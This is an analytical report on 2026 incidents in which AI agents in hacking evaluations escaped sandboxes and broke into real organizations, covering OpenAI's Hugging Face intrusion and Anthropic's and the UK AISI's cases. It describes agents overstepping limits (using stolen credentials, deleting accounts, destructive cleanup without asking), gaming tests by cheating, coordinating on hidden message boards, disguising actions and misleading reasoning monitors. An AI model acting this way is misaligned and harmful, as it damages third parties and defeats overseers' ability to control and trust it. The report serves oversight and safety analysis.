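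In one case, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking. In another, Sol found and used stored login credentials without permission. OpenAI suspected that Sol's greater persistence was part of the cause, and found that instructions to keep trying could make the problem worse. OpenAI had never seen Sol take a level 4 action, meaning one that was part of a broader misaligned plan.

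These warnings were a good guide to the kind of misbehavior that followed. But OpenAI had based them on coding work by its staff and gave no estimate of what thousands of agents might do in a hacking test.

### What outside evaluators expected

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published its own assessment of Sol on June 26. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It cheated so often that METR could not reliably measure its ability. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that Sol had a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a person about 11 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had already found that agents often violated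 constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks.

METR nevertheless called its findings "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment." OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's faults, so METR thought OpenAI would probably detect worse ones too. METR credited OpenAI with extensively monitoring models in internal use and with not training models in ways that might teach them to hide their reasoning. It also warned that this kind of evaluation could not confirm that the monitoring worked.

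METR was right about the models' behavior but too optimistic about detection. During the July attack, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, as METR would have expected, but OpenAI was not running its monitors on those tests.

### The attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In each task, an agent must break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages from an internal server.

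Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. A few staff used this model, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 gives the sequence of events.

On July 8, a day after the tests restarted following an outage, agents found flaws in the package server that let them reach the internet. They also began using the server as a message board. One agent asked for help with its task, and others found the request. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them on the board.

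The agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Within 13 hours, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16.

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Meanwhile, agents were breaking into OpenAI's research network. An alert on July 19 led staff to investigate, and the next day they connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

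### What METR and Redwood Research found

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on Sol.

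Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." That agent paused but carried on after another agent posted "GO." A few agents refused to take part.

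OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked. They had already gotten correct answers by cheating, but believed a grader would check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the answers would have earned full credit without the attack.

According to the July system card, a judge confirms that each successful attack used the intended flaw. If the published ExploitGym scores came from a version without that judge, they may include cheating. But the card described 869 tasks and the technical report 898, so OpenAI may have used more than one version.

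METR's investigators had unusual access, reading raw reasoning from about 1,300 agents, but their work had several limits. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, although METR said the report noted any redaction important to its conclusions. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. The records were also too long for three people to read, so they relied on Sol to analyze them, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. They did not catch Sol lying but could not rule it out. METR also admitted that its judgment calls were influenced by concern that companies might stop inviting outside investigators.

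The number of agents on the board is probably more reliable than the number in the attack, because a simple text search could find most of the board's users. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI responded to earlier problems, because that was outside the agreed scope. The evidence about who knew what therefore comes mostly from OpenAI and journalists.

### Who knew what

Agents first left a message for one another on the package server on May 12, two months before the attack. OpenAI's staff then had several chances to notice the problem.

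| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
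| July 4–5 | The server failed under the agents' activity, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | Staff had blocked the routes they knew about | OpenAI resumed the tests |

OpenAI did not say in its account whether the team reported what it had seen in May. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. But METR interviewed them after the attack, so the interviews do not show how many people knew at the time.

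The June 27 alert was the clearest missed chance to stop the agents. Responders knew, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, that agents were communicating and using the server to move through the network. They apparently did not know that agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before the alert. OpenAI does not explain why they let the run continue. In a hacking test, suspicious network activity can look like the test working as intended, much as O-ring damage came to look routine to NASA's engineers. If responders saw the activity that way, their mistake is understandable, but it also means that an alert alone was not an adequate safeguard.

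On July 5, staff treated the incident as an ordinary security breach and fixed the vulnerabilities they had found. Rebuilding the server happened to erase the message board. OpenAI says the leaders in charge did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although its responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

Restarting the tests was a reasonable decision without that information, which would have given the leaders good reason to expect another escape. The research model had trained while agents had a message board and internet access, and repairing the server did not change what the model had learned. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

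Top executives did receive a more general warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed them months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times had seen messages from the exchange, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the employees, who remained anonymous.

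The warning identified the gap in monitoring that mattered in this incident, although it did not predict an attack on another company and was one of many that executives at a large company receive. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and used it on most of its staff's work with coding agents. It later acknowledged that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident." Marcus argues that OpenAI should replace its management. Whether or not he is right, executives received and answered the warning, so poor communication between teams can't explain why the gap remained.

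OpenAI's two August 26 accounts differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," and in the shorter public post that they "should" have. Sabin (2026) wrote more bluntly in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

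Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI later fired safety staff involved in investigating the attack. Three of them published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. The firings could make other employees more reluctant to raise concerns, but they are not evidence of what anyone knew in June.

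### The July 20 post about long-running models

On the day staff connected the agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post about models that work for long periods. In it, the company wrote that it had not observed "any serious circumvention of safeguards" since restoring access to one such model several weeks earlier. Yet agents in OpenAI's training runs and tests had been getting around safeguards since at least late May.

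But the assurance covered only OpenAI staff's limited use of a model that had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Hugging Face attack came from evaluation runs, probably of a different model. OpenAI announced the Erdős result around May 20, and it began training the research model behind the attack in May or June. So the attack probably did not contradict the post, and even if the model was the same, the post concerned a different use.

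The evidence for the assurance was fairly thin. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that could have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI did not report how many sessions staff had run since restoring access, so nobody can use the rule of three to work out what a clean record would prove.

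The post also revealed another signal, from an internal evaluation of the same model before OpenAI paused access. The task was to train small language models quickly, and the model was told to post the results only on the company's Slack. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted them on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

OpenAI knew, probably by the end of June, that a persistent model might break out of a sandbox during a test. It responded sensibly where its staff used the model, by pausing access, writing new tests based on the failures and adding a monitor that checked whole sessions instead of single actions. OpenAI did not extend that protection to the hacking tests, where an escape was likely to be more dangerous.

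### Was it a rare combination?

Soon after the attack, a spokesperson called it "an unprecedented incident," according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). In August, OpenAI attributed it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": some tasks were impossible, the models kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goals. OpenAI also stressed that the main model was a prototype and that the tests lacked the safeguards it gives customers.

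The impossible tasks certainly mattered. The 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. But impossible tasks were common in this test. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw.

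OpenAI had also trained the research model to persist, and some of the training rewarded misbehavior. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that probing of off-limits systems and serious cases of unauthorized communication had both increased as training went on.

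Most of what led to the July attack, including the combination, had happened before, although the attack itself may have been the first of its kind. Agents had built a message board in May, and another group rebuilt one soon after the tests restarted. On May 26, agents in unrelated work used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there.

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June, which makes the July attack look less like an isolated accident. METR's October review of OpenAI's internal monitoring also found several ways an agent could avoid it. Other companies may have the same problem, since their agents have also improvised message boards, and Anthropic began reviewing its own tests in response to the attack.

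### A prototype without the usual safeguards

The prototype did most of the damage, as OpenAI says, but Sol took part too, and OpenAI had released Sol to the public on July 9, two days before the break-in. One Sol agent repeated an attack that others had worked out and ran code on a Hugging Face server. Another copied private data into a public dataset. Sol's 5% share does not show that it was much better behaved than the prototype, because that depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI was running. On July 19, a third model, from the same family as OpenAI's next release, Astra, gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems using material that earlier agents had left behind.

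OpenAI had rated Sol, which took part in the attack, below "Critical," the highest level of danger in its framework, because Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts thought the attack showed OpenAI's models had reached that level. The evidence for this is much stronger for the prototype than for Sol. The Sol agent that ran code was following a method it had not invented, so the attack does not refute Sol's rating.

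The statement that Sol had never acted as part of a broader misaligned plan was a worse guide to later behavior. It was about coding work and may well have been true on July 9, but within days Sol agents were using stolen access in an attack that hundreds of agents had planned together.

The strongest part of OpenAI's explanation is that the attack happened in tests that did not use the public product's safeguards. In experiments after the attack, the standard instructions and software that come with ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that customers faced much less risk than the attack implies. They also support the claim that the safeguards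 for GPT-5.6 were OpenAI's most robust yet, since that claim was about the public product.

A hundredfold reduction would still leave some risk, because agents that communicate do not fail independently. If 1 agent in 10,000 would find a way out of its sandbox, there is an 86% chance that at least one agent in a run of 20,000 will. The damage probably stops with one or two if the agents are isolated, but hundreds may follow if the first to escape can post its method where others will see it. The low rates in the system cards were useful for judging one agent working for one user, but much less reassuring about a large group.

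OpenAI also chose which protections to leave out. It had a good reason to turn off the safeguards that block hacking, because they would have stopped the models from doing the test. That reason doesn't apply to monitors that only read the models' reasoning and alert staff, since they can run without affecting the score.

In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz mainly criticizes OpenAI for treating the problem as "mostly prosaic," and also objects that the technical report contains almost none of the models' or employees' reasoning. The objection is a little unfair about the models, because the shorter post quotes them at length. The lack of employees' reasoning is more serious, because OpenAI did not publish the reasons for letting the June 27 run continue, which was probably the most important decision anyone made before the attack.

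On the whole, the evidence favors the critics who see a wider failure of training and oversight. OpenAI's response supports their view, since the company would have had little reason to do so much if it believed it had merely been unlucky. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. It also began adding checks for misaligned behavior throughout training and required monitoring of all training and evaluation in which models as capable as Sol use tools.

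OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be too optimistic, because staff had improved the monitors using what they learned from the attack. The alert of June 27, two weeks before the break-in, also did not prevent it. Under a more promising new rule, OpenAI expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

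### The case for gradual release

In the July 20 post, OpenAI argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. It said a company should therefore give a new model to a few people first, watch what happens, fix the problems and then expand access. Microsoft had defended the release of Bing with much the same argument.

The staff trial is reasonable evidence for this approach. Ordinary use revealed behavior that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and the company paused access before more people had the model. OpenAI reported that improving the model on tests based on those failures also made it safer in actual use. This depended on someone watching the model and being willing to stop it. Microsoft had also tried its chatbot with a limited group of public users, but the company missed the complaint that described the fault.

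The Hugging Face attack exposes a different weakness in gradual release, which limits how many people can use a model and is based on the assumption that testing before release is safe. The attack did its harm during testing. Releasing the research model more slowly would not have helped, since OpenAI never planned to release it.

When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, it launched tens of thousands of agents. It could have started with a few hundred and read their reasoning before running more. By the rule of three, if 1% of agents behave in some way, a sample of 300 independent agents has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does. More than 1% of the agents in the July tests ended up on the message board. Some joined only because others were already there, so the share might have been lower in a small trial. But many agents with impossible tasks had independently started looking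 for ways to cheat, and people reading their reasoning would probably have noticed.

A small trial also does not guarantee small effects. After the model in the staff trial posted its results on GitHub, OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants in the public contest had already seen the method. It was harmless and even useful, but OpenAI could no longer withdraw it. A series of record-setting entries later used it, including one by Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing.

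## Anthropic's claims about its best-aligned models

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its hacking tests. By the next day it had found that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations. Since the previous October, Anthropic had been publishing long assessments of its models' alignment, and in one it had called a model its best-aligned yet. The assessments also listed many faults in Anthropic's training and monitoring, so readers had far more information than the public had about Tay or Bing.

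### What Anthropic claimed

In the first of these assessments, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether a Claude model might act against the company's intentions in a way that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They focused on Claude Opus 4 and judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible." They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. An internal team and the independent evaluator METR reviewed the report with access to unpublished evidence. Both agreed with the risk level but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

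That estimate is almost impossible to test. Bowman and colleagues gave no number for "very low," and even a catastrophe would not refute a risk they had called "not fully negligible." A year without a catastrophe proves little either, since with a 5% annual risk, 95% of years would pass without one. METR's agreement was the best evidence available to outsiders.

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because the model was so good at hacking. The model's *System Card* (2026) called it Anthropic's best-aligned release "by a significant margin" on essentially every dimension the company could measure. In the same paragraph, it also warned that Mythos Preview probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date." Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, put the overall risk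 at "very low, but higher than for previous models."

Mythos 5 followed in June. Anthropic also released it to the public, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair ranked Mythos 5 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8 on alignment, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of every other earlier Claude model. It acknowledged that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a task, and that the model's internal activity suggested it recognized these actions as transgressions.

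### Safer behavior and greater risk

To explain how its best-aligned model could also be its riskiest, Anthropic compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on harder climbs. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but people give it four times as many unsupervised tasks, and its typical mistake does three times the damage. The expected harm is then 0.5 × 4 × 3 = 6 times as great.

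Anthropic's confidence may have added to the danger. Because Mythos Preview seemed reliable, staff used it more widely, often with more access and less supervision than earlier models.

Anthropic had substantial evidence for calling the model its "best-aligned." Testers who tried to get it to help with harmful tasks succeeded less than half as often as they had with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and deceptive behavior fell by more than half. Staff read hundreds or thousands of transcripts and generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test conversations. But an outside partner found that when testers started an early version partway through a session in which it had already begun to undermine AI research, it was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue.

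Anthropic had also been wrong about early versions of the model. Before letting staff use it widely, the company ran a 24-hour alignment check, its first of this kind, and the model passed. Staff then observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a sandbox and notify a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff.

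### The faults Anthropic listed in April

Anthropic reported that a technical error gave the software that scores the model access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. Anthropic tries to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its thinking, and the company's monitors read that reasoning to catch misbehavior. The same error had affected the training of two earlier models, and Anthropic did not know how much difference it had made.

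A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitors, and the best strategy found got past them almost every time. The monitors covered most of the staff's work with AI agents but not training or most evaluations. Anthropic also acknowledged that it sometimes set up its sandboxes incorrectly. In the most recent of four exercises, its alignment audit failed to identify a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, though the monitors caught it.

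Anthropic considered six ways a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe and gave reasons why each was unlikely. It rated every reason "weak" or "moderate" rather than "strong," so its conclusion of "very low" risk depended on combining them. That is reasonable if the reasons are independent, but several were not, because they relied on the same monitors or on the model's inability to deceive those monitors.

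Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) described more trouble in training. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began to game its rewards. By spring, staff were creating training exercises faster than they could check them. The company froze changes for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of the exercises. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty exercises as false alarms.

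Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these faults, but publishing them did not fix them. The company still had little real-time monitoring of its evaluations in July, when it discovered what its models had been doing during them.

### The break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models entered the real systems of three organizations. The models were supposed to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments. Anthropic reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

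The review also missed a break-in from January 2026, three months before Anthropic called the risk "very low." Anthropic found it in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, among some that its search had skipped. Anthropic then ran an automated search of about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The table shows how each model interpreted what it found.

| Model | How it interpreted the real systems | What it did |
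|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Tried eight times to abandon a broken task, but also entered an outsider's system and read one person's information |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that had agreed to take part | Took user data and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account |
| Mythos 5 | Possibly real at first, then a simulation | Published harmful code that 15 outside systems installed, then used a security company's leaked credentials |
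| Internal research model | A replica of the internet | Broke into one company's system, then recognized that the company was real and stopped |

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but most of the other runs probably gave the model less opportunity to break in. The models that broke in had an open connection, and most had a task they could not finish as intended. Anthropic has not published how often models break in under those conditions, which would be a more useful figure.

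### The UK government's case

On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed an incident from its hacking tests. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as it often did to measure a model's full ability.

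Agents took 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

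Mythos 5's rate of 21% is much higher than 1 in 23,500, which shows how much the conditions matter. The 21% is not a precise estimate, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI also worded the task badly in some runs, which led agents to believe they could not solve it by permitted means. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

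### How the diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure," where the harness is the software in which a model runs. The company argued that its models had believed, "arguably reasonably," that everything they found was part of a simulation. It was also encouraged that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped once it realized its target was real. Anthropic cautioned that three incidents were too few to establish a pattern.

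AISI's announcement five days later weakened that explanation. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so it had not made the mistake that Anthropic blamed for its own incidents. AISI could not tell to what extent its agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. By the end of August, Anthropic was attributing its incidents to two alignment problems as well as poor security.

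On September 9, Anthropic published a much longer analysis. Anthropic called the two problems biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when it could cause harm. The company also regretted making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed."

The best evidence of bias comes from a comparison in which researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the original had received, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the original had clearly recognized a sign that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but it rarely did so while trying to finish the task.

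Researchers also replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%. But it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. It gave up that route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated substitute.

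In another experiment, a reminder to stay within the limits of the task made the model stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the limits in every prompt. That is sensible, but these runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and an instruction given at the start may have little effect by the end.

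Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already accepted that the company was real, so evidence of this made no difference. It mostly assumed that it had permission. When researchers asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that its actions were unauthorized. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer instruction cut it to zero.

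The internal research model's encouraging behavior was mostly luck. When researchers replayed the point at which it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. More encouragingly, when they told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit, but the command to quit did not work. Some of these incidents might not have happened if the models had been able to give up.

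The July diagnosis correctly explained how the models reached the internet but was wrong about why they caused harm there. A sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic still maintains. But the company's operational mistake only gave the models an opportunity to cause harm, and whether they took it depended on their alignment.

Anthropic also wrote in September that it had found no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. This was true of its own four incidents, but not of Mythos 5 in general. In AISI's case, which the analysis did not cover, one agent disguised what it was doing and another left messages offering to work with other agents.

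### Would the monitors have noticed?

Anthropic tested several of its safeguards on the records of the three incidents it disclosed in July. The filters that protect Fable 5 would have blocked all three, which supports the company's view that ordinary customers faced much less risk. New software that monitors for sandbox escapes in real time also reliably caught this kind of behavior.

The monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards did worse. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. In April, Anthropic's main worry about monitoring had been that a model might hide its intentions, but Mythos 5's openly stated reasons misled the monitor. A company that monitors its models' reasoning should therefore also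 run a monitor that cannot see it.

### What the replications measured

Anthropic then simulated the incidents and tested eight models on them. In one scenario, the model had to complete a hacking exercise that it could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. In another, it had to do ordinary technical work that it could finish only by testing the boundary of its sandbox.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to escape the sandbox |
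|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 performed worse than all its other models in every replication, but its own chart shows that Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often. Mythos 5 was far worse than any other model in the hacking exercise, where the gap between 82% and 39% is too large to be explained by chance with 150 runs.

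These percentages do not show how often the models would misbehave in normal use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke them and nobody knows how often real work presents the same temptations. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had already written that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. That was true in these tests, but the same excuse was false in July. It is hard to tell from a simulation whether a model has correctly recognized a test or would always find a reason to think it is in one.

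Anthropic also designed the exercise partly around Mythos 5's worst known behavior, so that model was likely to do badly. AISI's results suggest that this selection on the outcome does not fully explain Mythos 5's poor result. AISI chose its challenge before anyone knew which model would misbehave, and Mythos 5 still had by far the most violations.

Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight models carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on faulty exercises did so in 38% of runs, which is good evidence that such exercises are dangerous. The published margin of error, 26% to 52%, is consistent with about 50 runs. If each of the other models had as many runs, the absence of attacks would show only that its true rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence by the rule of three.

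### The ranking of Mythos 5

In June, Anthropic ranked Mythos 5 about level with Opus 4.8 and ahead of all earlier models except Mythos Preview. The ranking was badly wrong for the long hacking tasks in the September exercise, which had no permitted solution. On those tasks, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about twice as often as Opus 4.8 and almost four times as often as Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7.

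Anthropic's June ranking may still have been a fair summary of the tests it was using at the time. On a new test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than Opus 4.8 and clearly worse than Mythos Preview. This is roughly where the June ranking placed it. But a ranking based on many tests can be accurate on average and still be useless for one kind of task. Anthropic acknowledged that it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

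Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions of it. The first practiced on exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The second did not, and its training also penalized unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

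Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left out the exercises. In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more of the exercises averaged about 2.8 on the test of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The decision resembles OpenAI's choice of a flattering version of GPT-4o, since in both cases a clear preference for one version outweighed a weak warning about its behavior. Anthropic's choice is easier to defend on the evidence available at the time, because Anthropic also suspected that the exercises made the model lazy. Still, a company with such ambiguous evidence can run more tests before choosing.

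### Was Mythos Preview the best-aligned model?

None of the four break-ins involved Mythos Preview, so they do not refute the claim that it was Anthropic's best-aligned model in April. The test of biased reasoning supports the claim, since Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4 and the older models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Anthropic created this test months after making the claim, so it could not have trained the model to do well on it. However, Anthropic did not include Mythos Preview in the two scenarios in the table, where Mythos 5 did so badly.

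The claim was therefore probably true by most of Anthropic's measures, but it was little help in predicting how often the model would misbehave. Anthropic's best-aligned model could still cause a few dozen significant incidents among staff, and customers can't learn much from a halved rate of deception without knowing the original rate. Anthropic did publish some absolute figures. For example, its monitors found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions with early versions, though that figure counts only what the monitors noticed.

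Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview, because only selected partners could use the model and Anthropic had designed most of the tests. Alongside the claim, Anthropic urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that would be hard to reverse. This warning was more useful to customers than the claim because they could act on it.

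### From "very low" risk to "low"

Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment "very low" in April and "low" in its August risk report. The wording had changed before the July incidents. In June, Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains that risk is low," and the word "remains" suggests that the company did not think it was changing anything. Without a scale, readers cannot tell how much more risk "low" means than "very low," if any.

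In April, Anthropic did not think its errors in training, monitoring and security posed significant risks for Mythos Preview, but it warned that they showed a standard of rigor that would be "insufficient for more capable future models." Mythos 5, which Anthropic called its most capable model yet, followed two months later. The company also left the details of some monitoring weaknesses out of the public report so that future models would not learn about them. This precaution is sensible, but without those details outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses were.

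The April conclusion also depended partly on Anthropic's doubt that Mythos Preview could reliably hide complex misbehavior. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its goals, so low risk is not evidence of good alignment. This kind of safety is also temporary, and Anthropic acknowledged that it would probably assign a higher risk to a much more capable model with the same tendencies.

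The four break-ins do not refute the claim of "low" risk either, because that claim was about catastrophes. But they harmed real organizations, and many readers might assume that a low risk from misalignment would rule out such harm.

### How thorough was the search?

The argument that the four break-ins were exceptional depends on Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search covered training exercises and many evaluations unrelated to hacking.

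Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a July case in which the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable."

Anthropic said it had found no other cases of similar or worse severity, which does not rule out milder ones. In August, it had reported that models exploited badly configured sandboxes in its own evaluations without compromising any outside system. In the simulated tests, seven of the eight models sometimes tried to escape their sandboxes during ordinary technical work, which suggests that the problem is not confined to hacking exercises.

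### Newer models and the suspicion of being tested

In September, Anthropic made a more careful claim about two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. It said they took harmful actions in simulations "substantially less often" than Mythos 5, but still "at concerning rates."

This claim is more useful than "best-aligned" because Anthropic published absolute rates to support it and described the tasks. For example, Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape the sandbox, but both newer models took a severely harmful action in almost a third of the hacking exercises.

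Such rates are harder to apply to real work because a model may recognize that it is being tested. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed significant rates of this evaluation awareness and did not always mention it.

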